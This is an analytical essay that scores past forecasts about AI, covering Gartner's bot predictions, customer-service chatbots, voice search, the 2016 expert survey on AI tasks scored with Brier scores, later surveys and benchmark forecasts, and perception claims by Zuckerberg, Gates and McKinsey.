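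The forecast that people would have more conversations with bots than with their spouses cannot be settled, because nobody defined a conversation or counted any. It also holds for any unmarried person who has used a voice assistant once. For married people it was almost certainly wrong, because fewer than a quarter of Americans in the 2018 survey used voice at least once a day.

Gartner's other forecasts about bots are no easier to score:

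- Gartner (2015) expected "smart agents" to "facilitate 40 percent of mobile interactions" by 2020. A keyboard that suggests the next word might count as facilitating an interaction, so the forecast cannot be settled.
- Gartner (2017) expected brands that adapted their websites early to voice and picture search to raise their online revenue by 30% by 2021. Online sales jumped in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a brand could have gained 30% without any help from voice, and nobody can separate the two.
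- The same release expected more than half of enterprises to spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps by 2021. This is the best wording of the three, because a survey of budgets could have decided it, but I have found no such survey and leave it unsettled.

Plummer claimed in 2016 that 78% of Gartner's earlier predictions had been accurate, according to CMO. Given how Gartner words its predictions, that percentage depends heavily on who judges them.

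### Bots that answer customers

In 2016 technology companies expected bots to take over much of the work of call centres and shop assistants. Facebook opened its Messenger service to companies' bots that April, and Mark Zuckerberg said he had never met anyone who liked phoning a business. Facebook was also testing M, an assistant inside Messenger that could book a restaurant or choose a present. Software drafted M's answers, and employees corrected them or did the task themselves. Facebook hoped the software would eventually learn to work without them. It closed M in January 2018, having offered it only to a small group in California. An insider told Wired that M had never handled more than about 30% of requests without human help.

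Language models have made such bots far more capable. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, announced in February 2024 that its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

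In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted it still needed the jobs, apologised and withdrew the cuts.

Retailers have had some success with simpler requests. The company that runs most IKEA shops said in 2023 that its chatbot had dealt with 47% of call-centre queries over two years, and it retrained thousands of call-centre workers, many as furnishing advisers. PPC Land reported in July 2026 that Google's automated support resolves 75% of queries from its advertising customers without human help. However, that figure may include advertisers who gave up, and it doesn't measure how frustrated customers were.

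One of the tasks in the 2016 survey was to handle phone banking as well as human staff do, without annoying customers more. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and the most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Those answers were about AI in general, and people who complain about bots may still be content with a two-minute answer. Klarna's satisfaction figures are more relevant, but they are the company's own, and its human staff probably got the harder cases, which would lower the staff's scores.

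A fair test would send callers to a machine or a person at random and ask both groups the same questions afterwards. Without such a test, I think that by 2026 a machine can do routine phone banking, such as replacing a lost card, about as well as staff can. It remains unproven that a machine can do the whole job as well. A caller who disputes a payment needs somebody with the authority to refund it, and a bank may not give a machine that authority even if it handles the conversation well.

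### Why people went on typing

Ng co-wrote a study, described in Language Log's *Voice recognition for English and Mandarin typing revisited*, which found that speech was three times faster than typing on a phone in both English and Mandarin. Voice search has not taken over despite this advantage, which suggests that speed of entry does not decide people's habits.

Searches are short, though, and search engines finish them for you. Suppose a four-word query takes six seconds to type in full and two to say. Suggestions cut the typing to three seconds, so speaking saves only one. If the computer mishears, the user spends perhaps three seconds noticing and three more typing the query after all. Speaking then saves time only if the chance of a mistake is below

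1 / (3 + 3) ≈ 17%

With 5% of words wrong, about the rate Microsoft reached on telephone calls in 2017, the chance of at least one mistake in four words is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The timings are invented, and a search engine can often guess the right word anyway. But the example shows how an error rate that counted as human parity could still leave a user no better off. Speaking saves much more time on a long message than on a search, which may be why Chinese speakers use voice so readily for messages, a habit one of Clark's correspondents remarked on.

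A year after the forecast, Ng acknowledged that speech was "largely used by technology enthusiasts" (Harris, 2015, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*). Computers were slow to reply and easily confused, and users couldn't interrupt them. Ng doubted that a computer could cope with a caller who gave a phone number and then corrected the last digit. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that most spoken queries to Baidu were still simple ones, about the weather or air pollution. *Voice Search and Typed Search Performance Comparison on Baidu Search System* (2019) examined how Chinese students searched and found that some still had difficulty with voice, though it analysed only eight of them closely.

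Later systems fixed much of this, but better accuracy does not remove the other obstacles. Reading is faster than listening, and a reader can skip down a page of results while a listener has to wait for each one. Other people can also overhear spoken searches. In CNNIC's survey, 76.5% of search users had searched for work or study and 70.5% for specialist information such as medical or legal advice, and few people want to ask about a medical problem aloud in a shared office.

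A Baidu employee told Emerj that speech had to become so easy that "you don't even have to think about whether you would use it". Speech has come closest to that when people's hands and eyes are busy. In the 2018 American survey, the car was the most common place to use voice, at 35%, and directions were the most common request. Better recognition makes voice more useful to drivers without increasing the time people spend driving.

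## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, scored task by task

In the spring of 2016, several hundred researchers gave probabilities for what they expected AI to do on a fixed list of tasks. Because the list was fixed, the survey is a much fairer guide to what specialists believed than the predictions of better-known researchers such as Ng and Hinton.

### Four tasks each

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the survey and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

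With so few replies, people with strong opinions could have distorted the results. To reduce this risk, the invitation did not mention what the survey was about, and the questions took only 12 minutes. Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied. Those who did reply were somewhat newer to the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and less often cited. But neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI, so these differences probably had little effect on the results.

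The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each respondent got four at random. Thirteen concerned pictures, speech or language. The question took two forms. On the fixed-probabilities form, respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. On the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

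The medians below come from *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI. The publication also includes the full questions. Most of these tasks had 30 to 50 respondents across the two forms, so a typical median is based on about twenty answers and could have changed with a few different respondents.

| Task | Years until a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | Chance (%) within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
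|---|---|---|
| Rosetta: translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document, as well as a team of experts | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20 / 50 / 95 |
| Subtitles: translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30 / 50 / 90 |
| Translate: match a fluent but unskilled human translator | 3 / 7 / 15 | 50 / 65 / 94.5 |
| Phone bank: serve callers as well as human operators | 3 / 6 / 10 | 40 / 75 / 99 |
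| Class: sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 50 / 75 / 99 |
| One-shot: recognise an object after one labelled picture, as well as a typical person | 4.5 / 8 / 20 | 25 / 60 / 90 |
| Video scene: turn a short video into a 3D model and film it from a new angle | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 70 / 99 |
| Transcribe: match a typical person on varied accents in noise | 5 / 10 / 20 | 65 / 95 / 99 |
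| Read aloud: sound like a voice actor to an expert listener | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50 / 90 / 99 |
| Factoid: answer simple factual questions from the web better than an expert | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50 / 82.5 / 99 |
| Open quest: the same for open-ended factual questions | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50 / 65 / 90 |
| Unkn quest: give good answers where no definite answer exists | 4 / 10 / 17.5 | 40 / 70 / 90 |
| Essay: write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2 / 7 / 15 | 25 / 50 / 90 |

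A task counts as "feasible" if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. A task that a lab first manages in the spring of 2027 may well have been feasible in mid-2026, when the ten-year forecasts came due, so any verdict that a task was not feasible by then is still provisional.

### The score after six and a half years

In March 2023 Levermore scored all 32 tasks, using the answers of the respondents who had given dates. About six and a half years had passed since the survey. He subtracted one year because of the definition of "feasible" and worked out the probability these respondents had given to each task being feasible within five and a half years.

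The researchers mostly hadn't given a probability for the date on which Levermore scored them, because the form asked only for the dates at which a task would reach three set probabilities. He therefore rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed, and used 10% if none had. For Transcribe, the 10% date was five years after the survey and the 50% date was ten years after, so he counted the forecast as 10%.

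He judged that machines could do 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26 or 0.27, as his summary and main text differ) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so on average the respondents had the pace about right.

It is less clear that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore checked the ordering by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31, much worse than the real forecasts' score. But that was one random shuffle, and under his scoring rule the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The respondents' ordering was modestly better than chance.

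The 13 tasks about pictures, speech and language did worse than the rest. Levermore counted six of them as done. Two of those, Class and Factoid, had a forecast of 50%, and the other four had 10%. The seven that he counted as not done all had 10%. The score is therefore

(2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 13 = 3.81 / 13 ≈ 0.29

The other 19 tasks, mostly games, robotics, mathematics and the arts, score 0.16.

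Video scene, Transcribe, Open quest and Unkn quest account for 3.24 of the 3.81 points. All four happened after a forecast of 10%, and rounding those forecasts down made little difference to the score. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives the four tasks a chance of 14 to 20%, so the respondents did think them unlikely by then. Doing the same for all 13 tasks only lowers the score to about 0.28. Levermore noted that, compared with the forecasts, progress had been faster in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

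Some of Levermore's verdicts could have gone the other way. Changing a task with a 10% forecast from "not done" to "done" adds 0.8 points, which raises the overall score for the 32 tasks by 0.025. Levermore at first doubted that a machine could explain its moves in a computer game, then changed his mind, which raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander made his own list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and counted the history essay as done, which Levermore did not. Counting it as done raises Levermore's score to 0.24. Alexander also dates Transcribe to 2022 in one table and gives it no date in the next.

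### Ten more verdicts

The evidence in earlier sections is enough to judge three of the 13 tasks. Machines have achieved Transcribe. They have also achieved Translate, since by 2025 they could translate most popular languages better than an unskilled bilingual. Phone bank remains unproven.

**Questions.** One of the survey's examples for Factoid was how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. An expert with internet access would rarely get such a question wrong, so a machine could be quicker but hardly more accurate. (The answer to this one depends on whether introduced species are counted along with the three native ones.) Levermore and Alexander both counted the task as done by early 2023. That was a little generous, because the first version of ChatGPT often made things up and could not search the web, which the task's wording required. Chatbots now search the web routinely, and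 the task was clearly feasible well before mid-2026.

The open-ended questions included why the lights dim when a microwave oven is switched on. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, which searched the web and wrote answers with references. Judges preferred its answers to those of people doing the same job 56% of the time. Those people were not experts, but systems have improved greatly since then, so this verdict is also fairly safe.

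"Unkn quest" is the easiest of the three to pass, because it requires only "good answers" to questions such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, with no specified person to beat. Alexander dated its completion to 2022, and even someone who found ChatGPT's early answers bland would struggle to deny that AI can do it now.

**The history essay.** Levermore had reason for his doubts, as a history teacher rated two ChatGPT essays below average early in 2023. That March, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. GPT-5.2's poor marks on the University of Tokyo's essay questions in 2026 hardly count against that result, because Tokyo's examiners set a much higher standard than a high-school teacher.

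The requirement to pass plagiarism detectors is harder to interpret. In 2016, "plagiarism detector" meant software that checks for passages copied from existing texts, and newly written text passes it easily. Many schools now use software that tries to detect AI writing, which is a different and unreliable test. Machines could do this task in 2023 by the 2016 meaning of the term.

**Unfamiliar objects.** The Class task required a system to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects after training on labelled pictures of other things. The system had to do this "correctly", but the survey set no pass mark, so scoring the task takes some judgement. CLIP's 2021 results on ImageNet are good evidence that networks could do this. Levermore counted the task as done and Alexander dated it to 2021, which seems right.

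The verdict on one-shot learning is less certain. The survey's example was recognising platypuses in nature photographs after seeing one picture of a platypus. Current chatbots accept several pictures at once, so a user can show one an object and ask whether it appears in the next photograph. But the training data of a network trained on billions of web pictures already includes platypuses. A fair test would need objects that were never on the web, and people would have to attempt the same pictures. "Feasible" requires only that a leading lab could have built a system to pass such a test by mid-2026, which is very likely, so the task is scored "probably done".

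Levermore's table calls the Video scene task "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task. The survey's task was to start with a short video, such as a walk through a house, and generate a video of the same scene as if filmed along a very different path. In 2020 researchers introduced neural radiance fields, which learn a three-dimensional model of a scene from ordinary pictures and then show it convincingly from new viewpoints. Neither this method nor a person could determine what was behind a door that the camera never passed. Alexander's date of 2021 is reasonable for the parts of a scene that the first video shows.

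**Reading aloud.** In 2022 researchers at Microsoft reported that listeners rated sentences read by their system as highly as recordings of a human reader. The survey's task was harder, because it specified a passage, a voice actor and an expert listener. An actor reading a passage has to decide which words to stress and vary the delivery from one sentence to the next. Tests on single sentences miss some of the faults, as they do in translation. Artificial voices have improved a lot since 2022, so this task too was probably feasible by mid-2026, though a published test with expert listeners would be much better evidence.

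**New languages.** The closest thing to the Rosetta task is Google's experiment in which Gemini 1.5 Pro learned Kalamang from a grammar book. Later experiments suggested that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. That is encouraging for the Rosetta task, because a bilingual document consists of translated examples. But Google compared the model with only one human learner, and nobody has compared a model with a team of experts, as the survey specified.

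The subtitles task has two problems. It sets no standard for how well the system must translate, and it assumes an unlimited supply of films in a language for which the system has no other data. Any real language with that many films also has plenty of books and websites. A lab could imitate the situation by removing all other material in Danish, for example, from its training data, but it would have little reason to spend the money. Both language tasks may well have been feasible by mid-2026, but neither can be settled without a test.

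The table compares these verdicts with the dates by which respondents gave even odds.

| Task | Even odds by | Levermore, 2023 | Feasible by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | End of 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Factoid | 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Phone bank | 2022 | No | Cannot be settled |
| Translate | 2023 | No | Yes |
| Essay | 2023 | No | Yes |
| One-shot | 2024 | No | Probably |
| Video scene | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
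| Transcribe | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Open quest | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Unkn quest | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Read aloud | 2026 | No | Probably |
| Subtitles | 2026 | No | Cannot be settled |
| Rosetta | 2036 | No | Cannot be settled |

### The ten-year odds

Respondents who filled in the other form estimated each task's chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The 13 median chances add up to 5.45, so these respondents expected five or six of the tasks to be feasible by now. About ten are, and possibly all 13.

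If all 13 count as done, the Brier score is

4.60 / 13 ≈ 0.35

If Rosetta, Subtitles and Phone bank do not count, it is

3.40 / 13 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the respondents did no better in either calculation. Nearly all the median forecasts were at or below 50%, so they score worse the more tasks machines are judged to have achieved. Essay and One-shot, each forecast at 25%, added the most to the penalty and together make up a third of it in the second calculation. If One-shot were also judged not achieved, the score would improve to 0.22. Changing the verdict on Read aloud would make no difference, because its forecast was 50%.

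The tasks are not independent, so it would be harsh to dismiss the researchers' judgment on the basis of these results. A single development, large language models trained on huge amounts of text, enabled machines to translate, answer all three kinds of question and write the essay. A respondent who correctly gave such a breakthrough a 40% chance would look badly wrong on five tasks at once. The ten successes are therefore much weaker evidence that the forecasts were too low than ten independent successes would be.

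### Dates or chances

The two forms measure the same belief. Someone who says it will take ten years to reach a 50% chance should also say that the chance within ten years is 50%. Respondents got their forms at random, so the groups' answers should have matched, apart from chance differences between the groups.

People who gave dates and people who gave chances made different forecasts. The dates implied at least a 50% chance within ten years for 12 of the 13 tasks, all but Rosetta. People who gave chances put the ten-year figure at 50% or more for only seven. For Phone bank, the ten-year figure was 90% among people who gave dates and 40% among those who gave chances. The gap was nearly as large for Factoid (90% and 50%) and Class. The chances implied later arrival than the dates for eight tasks, the same for three, and earlier for two, Rosetta and Transcribe.

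AI Impacts says that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates. Levermore disputed "consistently" after checking ten of the 32 tasks. He found that the probabilities implied later arrival on five, the same on three and earlier on two. He counted Transcribe among the later ones, but a 65% chance within ten years is more optimistic than even odds at ten years, so the correct split is four later, three the same and three earlier. But his sample left out Phone bank and Factoid, where the gaps are largest. The effect is common and sometimes huge, but it doesn't appear on every task.

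The reason is uncertain. One possibility is that some respondents said "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", an answer they couldn't give when asked for dates. Some of the results also look more like round numbers than careful estimates. Six of the 13 median chances for ten years are exactly 50%, and six of the 13 even-odds dates are exactly ten years away.

The form of the question also affects how accurate the forecasters appear. By Levermore's rounding rule, the people who gave dates expected 7.3 of the 13 tasks within ten years and score 0.24. Their score is the same whether or not the three unsettled tasks count, because they gave Rosetta 10% and Phone bank 90%, and the two changes cancel out. The people who gave chances score 0.35 or 0.26, depending on whether those tasks count. Both groups were drawn from the same researchers, so the difference is weak evidence about expertise. It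 also doesn't show that asking for dates is better in general, because progress was faster than either group expected and any wording that made people more optimistic would have improved their scores.

The history essay shows how easily the choice of question form can mislead a reader. Alexander praises the respondents for predicting it "exactly right" in 2023, but that is the median only from people who gave dates. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either form, so they averaged the two and published 2026. The people who gave chances thought it had only a 25% chance of being feasible by 2026.

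### Tasks and jobs

The wording made an even bigger difference to the survey's most famous question, about when machines will surpass people at everything. One version asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for all tasks and within 122 years for all jobs.

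The gap is wider in the probabilities. The median respondent gave all tasks a 10% chance within 20 years and all jobs a 0.01% chance, a thousandfold difference.

The order of the questions may explain some of this. Before answering about all jobs, respondents considered truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first makes "all jobs" less abstract. Respondents gave even odds of automation within 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 50 for AI researchers and 100 for the job they had thought of.

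AI Impacts warns against comparing the survey's tasks with its jobs, even when the names are similar. The tasks included mathematical research, for example, and the jobs included AI researcher. People expect a whole job to take longer to automate than the task it is named after, and the record of radiology suggests they are right. The phone-banking forecast likewise covered only the task of serving callers, not the closure of banks' call centres.

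### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked almost the same questions again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 738 people replied, 17% of those contacted. A third survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 respondents from a wider set of conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the forecast dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016. The new dates were later for 15 of the tasks.

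AI had advanced quickly in those years, so the dates should have moved closer, or at least stayed the same. Some of the new answers were also plainly wrong. The program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander counts five tasks that ChatGPT could do when it was released, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected AI to need between four and ten years to do them.

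One explanation is that respondents didn't expect a survey about the future to include things that had already happened, so they assumed the questions meant something harder. That could explain the poker answer but, as Alexander points out, not the answers about the five ChatGPT tasks, which no machine could do at the time of the survey.

Alexander favors the explanation that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. They say "five years" for something hard but within sight. He finds that the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, half the shift expected if people had kept giving the same number of years.

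Alexander's figures for the 13 tasks here only partly support his account. In 2016, the respondents who gave dates put even odds on six of the tasks being achieved within ten years, or by 2026. An unchanged forecast would have been four years in 2022. The median that year was five years for four of the six, and the one-year difference may be only rounding, since few people answer "four" when they can say "five". Three tasks fit his account well because the forecast time remaining hardly shrank. It went from 5 years to 4.5 for Factoid and from 6 to 5 for Phone bank, and stayed at ten for Unkn quest.

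Two other factors probably contributed. Each respondent answered questions on about four randomly chosen tasks, so most were commenting on work outside their specialism, and a vision researcher may not have heard about Pluribus. Standards may also have risen. By 2022 researchers had seen language models write fluent nonsense, which may have made them interpret "better than an expert" more strictly than people who had never seen a system come close.

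The drift was not steady. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which forecasts for nearer-term tasks had moved earlier, but many of its questions had been reworded, and the 2016 survey shows that wording can change the answers a lot. Forecasts moved earlier again after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks became earlier and 11 became later, with an average shift of one year earlier, and the date for machines being able to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047.

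Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They note that individual answers differ so widely that most must be wrong, and that small changes in wording greatly alter the results. They still think the averages deserve some weight, because averaging many poor guesses can give a fairly accurate answer. The 2016 medians are a reasonable example, since they were too cautious about language and too optimistic about robots and games, but not far off overall.

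### Five benchmarks, one year ahead

A recent survey avoided most of these problems by asking about published scores. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast how AI would do in 2025, and 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

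| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday tasks on a computer screen | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

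Two forecasts were almost exact, one was seven points too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. Epoch AI calls the median forecast basically right except on Cybench, but it wrote that when the OSWorld result was 66.3% and the OSWorld miss was smaller. Many forecasters expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because such scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

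These people had advantages over the 2016 respondents. They were predicting one year ahead instead of ten, and they knew the latest score, so they only had to judge how far it would rise. Nobody had to decide afterwards what "as well as a human" meant.

A precise question did not guarantee an accurate forecast, however. The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for questions like these than for benchmarks.

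Benchmark forecasts are not always so accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of experts on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark keeps adding problems, and later sets may be harder, but the experts' forecast was probably about five years too slow.

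## Broad claims of human-level senses and language

The 2016 survey asked researchers about one task at a time. Executives and commentators often made a single claim about seeing, hearing and language together, and no one test can settle a claim like that. It comes true only if every part of it does. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three abilities an 80% chance of arriving on time. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is

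0.8³ ≈ 51%

Neural networks drove progress in all three areas, so the outcomes aren't independent, and the chance that all three come true is somewhere between 51% and 80%. Even so, a forecast made of three likely parts can have little more than an even chance of being right.

### A goal and a possibility

In *AI systems will be better than humans, says Zuckerberg*, Karerat describes two systems behind Mark Zuckerberg's plan to surpass the human senses. One would detect everything in an image or video, including the background and the location. The other would transcribe speech, translate text and answer questions.

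Zuckerberg gave a timescale for the plan in an interview quoted in Business Insider India's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015). He did so again on an investor call the following April. BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* has the fullest record of that call.

| | November 2015 | April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | One of Facebook's "goals" | "I think it's possible" |
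| Abilities | Vision, hearing, language, "general cognition" | Seeing, hearing, language |
| Standard | "better than human level" at all of them | "better than people at each of those things" |
| Thinking | Included, as "general cognition" | Excluded |
| Last date | November 2025 | April 2026 |

Both statements give a period of five to ten years. Between the two, Zuckerberg told Facebook's developer conference that the company wanted systems "better than people in perception". Fortune's *Facebook's CEO talks about a virtual and augmented future* (2016) reports this goal but gives no date for it.

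Dropping "general cognition" made the claim much easier to score. By November 2025 chatbots were better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, and nobody can say which is better overall without a list of which kinds count. Zuckerberg said on the investors' call that better senses wouldn't mean computers would be "thinking or be generally better".

The April claim still needs a definition of "better". The table scores it as of April 2026 under three readings.

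| | On standard benchmarks | In typical use | In every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Right | Cannot be settled | Wrong |
| Hearing | Right | Probably right | Wrong |
| Language | Right | Probably right | Wrong |

By April 2026, systems had matched or beaten people on well-known tests of all three abilities, but those results are not enough to show that Zuckerberg was right. Microsoft had already reached the human score on ImageNet before he made either statement, so he must have meant something more by seeing better than people.

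In typical use, a system that transcribes one clear speaker, or translates a news story between two major languages, will probably do it better than the average person who tries. Vision is harder to judge. Meta's Perception Encoder misidentified roughly one household object in eight on ObjectNet in 2025, and few people would mistake a hammer or a chair that often. The strongest chatbots of early 2026 may well have done better, but a fair comparison would have to test people and machines on the same everyday scenes.

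Machines do not match people at vision, speech recognition or translation in every condition. Radiologists still read unusual scans better than general-purpose models, fluent speakers of many small languages understand speech in those languages better than any system does, and in 2025 people translated into Icelandic better than the best machine.

Typical use is probably closest to what Zuckerberg had in mind, because he was explaining how Facebook would choose what to show people. Hoffman's *Facebook, Zuckerberg Want to Build A.I. That's "More Perceptive Than People"* gives Zuckerberg's example. Facebook could tell that a user had liked something, but not what was in the photo, who was in the video or what the linked article said. For that purpose a system has to look at millions of posts, which no staff could do, but it doesn't have to see better than a person looking carefully.

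He also predicted that Facebook's systems would "deeply understand" photos, videos and links in "a five or 10-year period". The technology arrived in time. By 2024, a model could describe a photograph, summarise a film and answer questions about a long document. Facebook may not use such a model on every post, since running one costs far more than counting likes, and only the company knows how much of its feed depends on it.

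The word "possible" makes the main forecast very hard to refute. If it means a 90% chance, a miss scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. If it means 10%, a miss scores only 0.01. Someone who chooses the meaning afterwards can claim 90% after a success and 10% after a failure, and score 0.01 either way. Taken literally, the forecast would be false only if nobody could have built such systems by April 2026, and the fact that nobody did wouldn't prove that. A stated goal is even harder to refute, because Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had the goal could be true even if Facebook missed it by decades.

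Press coverage often made Zuckerberg's forecast sound firmer than it was. BigDATAwire's article begins by saying that machine learning "will match and exceed" people at vision and speech recognition. Williams's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* has an equally bold headline, but explains that he was talking only about basic perception.

### Bill Gates and "very good"

On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates what personal computing would be like in 2045. Gates replied that he expected vision, speech understanding and translation to "be very good" within 10 years, that is, by January 2025. Latin Post's *Bill Gates Reddit Ask Me Anything* (2015) reproduces his reply as he typed it, with a word missing: "Even in the next 10 problems like vision". Design News (2015) supplies "years", which must be right, as he had just been talking about the next 30 years.

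Gates's prediction was right. By that date systems could describe photographs to blind people, understand speech despite background noise and translate well between major languages. "Very good" doesn't mean as good as a person, so a system could make plenty of mistakes and still qualify. Gates also didn't specify whom the systems had to serve well. Translation into some small languages was still poor, but translation as a whole was arguably very good.

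According to Reid, Gates said in February 2018 that vision and speech were already "largely solved". But systems were still doing badly on dinner-party speech and, in tests a year later, on photographs of objects in unusual positions. His original estimate of ten years was much better than the three years this remark implies.

The other half of Gates's 2015 forecast was that robot tasks such as "picking fruit or moving a hospital patient will be solved". That was wrong at least about moving patients. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that no robot has yet shown it can repeatedly help people in and out of bed, or on and off a toilet. Brooks has built robots for decades and is openly scornful of his rivals' claims, but a hospital could hardly use a machine that failed his test. Pictures and sentences only need interpreting, while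 a patient has weight, may slip or grab hold, and can be hurt by a small error in force. Gates treated moving and seeing as the same kind of problem and predicted that both would be solved within ten years.

### McKinsey dates each ability

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, broke its broad claims into parts. Manyika, Chui and colleagues (2017), in *A Future That Works*, analysed how far machines could automate the world's work and how fast. The institute's method has four steps:

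1. Divide about 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities. Slides from McKinsey (2024) use the example of shop assistants, who greet customers, answer questions about products, demonstrate them, process sales and clean the shop.
2. Identify the capabilities that the activities require. The list includes sensory perception, recognising known patterns, logical reasoning, creativity, and understanding and producing natural language.
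3. Ask experts when technology will reach the level of the median person at each capability, and when it will reach the top quarter.
4. Use those dates to estimate when a machine could do each activity.

The human baseline is therefore a typical worker doing the sort of task businesses pay for, which is far clearer than Zuckerberg's "people". But McKinsey took its dates from experts' opinions and did not give workers and machines the same test.

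In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, the institute published new estimates. The dates below, from McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, are estimates of when technology would reach the median human level.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | about 2055 | about 2025 |
| Creativity | about 2048 | about 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | about 2043 | about 2023 |
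| Sensing emotions | about 2037 | about 2030 |
| Coordinating with several others | about 2045 | about 2035 |
| Producing natural language | | no change |
| Sensory perception | | no change |

These appear to be the late ends of ranges. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* says that the earliest year for language understanding moved from 2027 to 2023, so the full range would have gone from 2027–2055 to 2023–2025.

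The 28-year range from 2017 probably started too late. Its first year hasn't begun, yet GPT-4 earned top grades on American exams in biology and history in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it would have been hard to find a written business task on which the median worker clearly understood the text better than the best chatbot. Machines remain unproven in phone banking, which could count in the range's favor, but part of what they lack there is authority rather than an understanding of language.

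The 2023 estimates deserve less credit than their accuracy suggests, because several of the new dates were the year of publication and so described what experts thought language models could already do. The later dates were real forecasts, in which McKinsey expected technology to reach the median human level at most of the capabilities by 2030 and to compete with the top quarter of people at all of them before 2040.

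The predicted date for perception did not change. Image recognition and transcription had already improved greatly before January 2017, and the experts had presumably allowed for that. BERT, the first language model to sharply raise scores on reading tests, did not appear until almost two years later.

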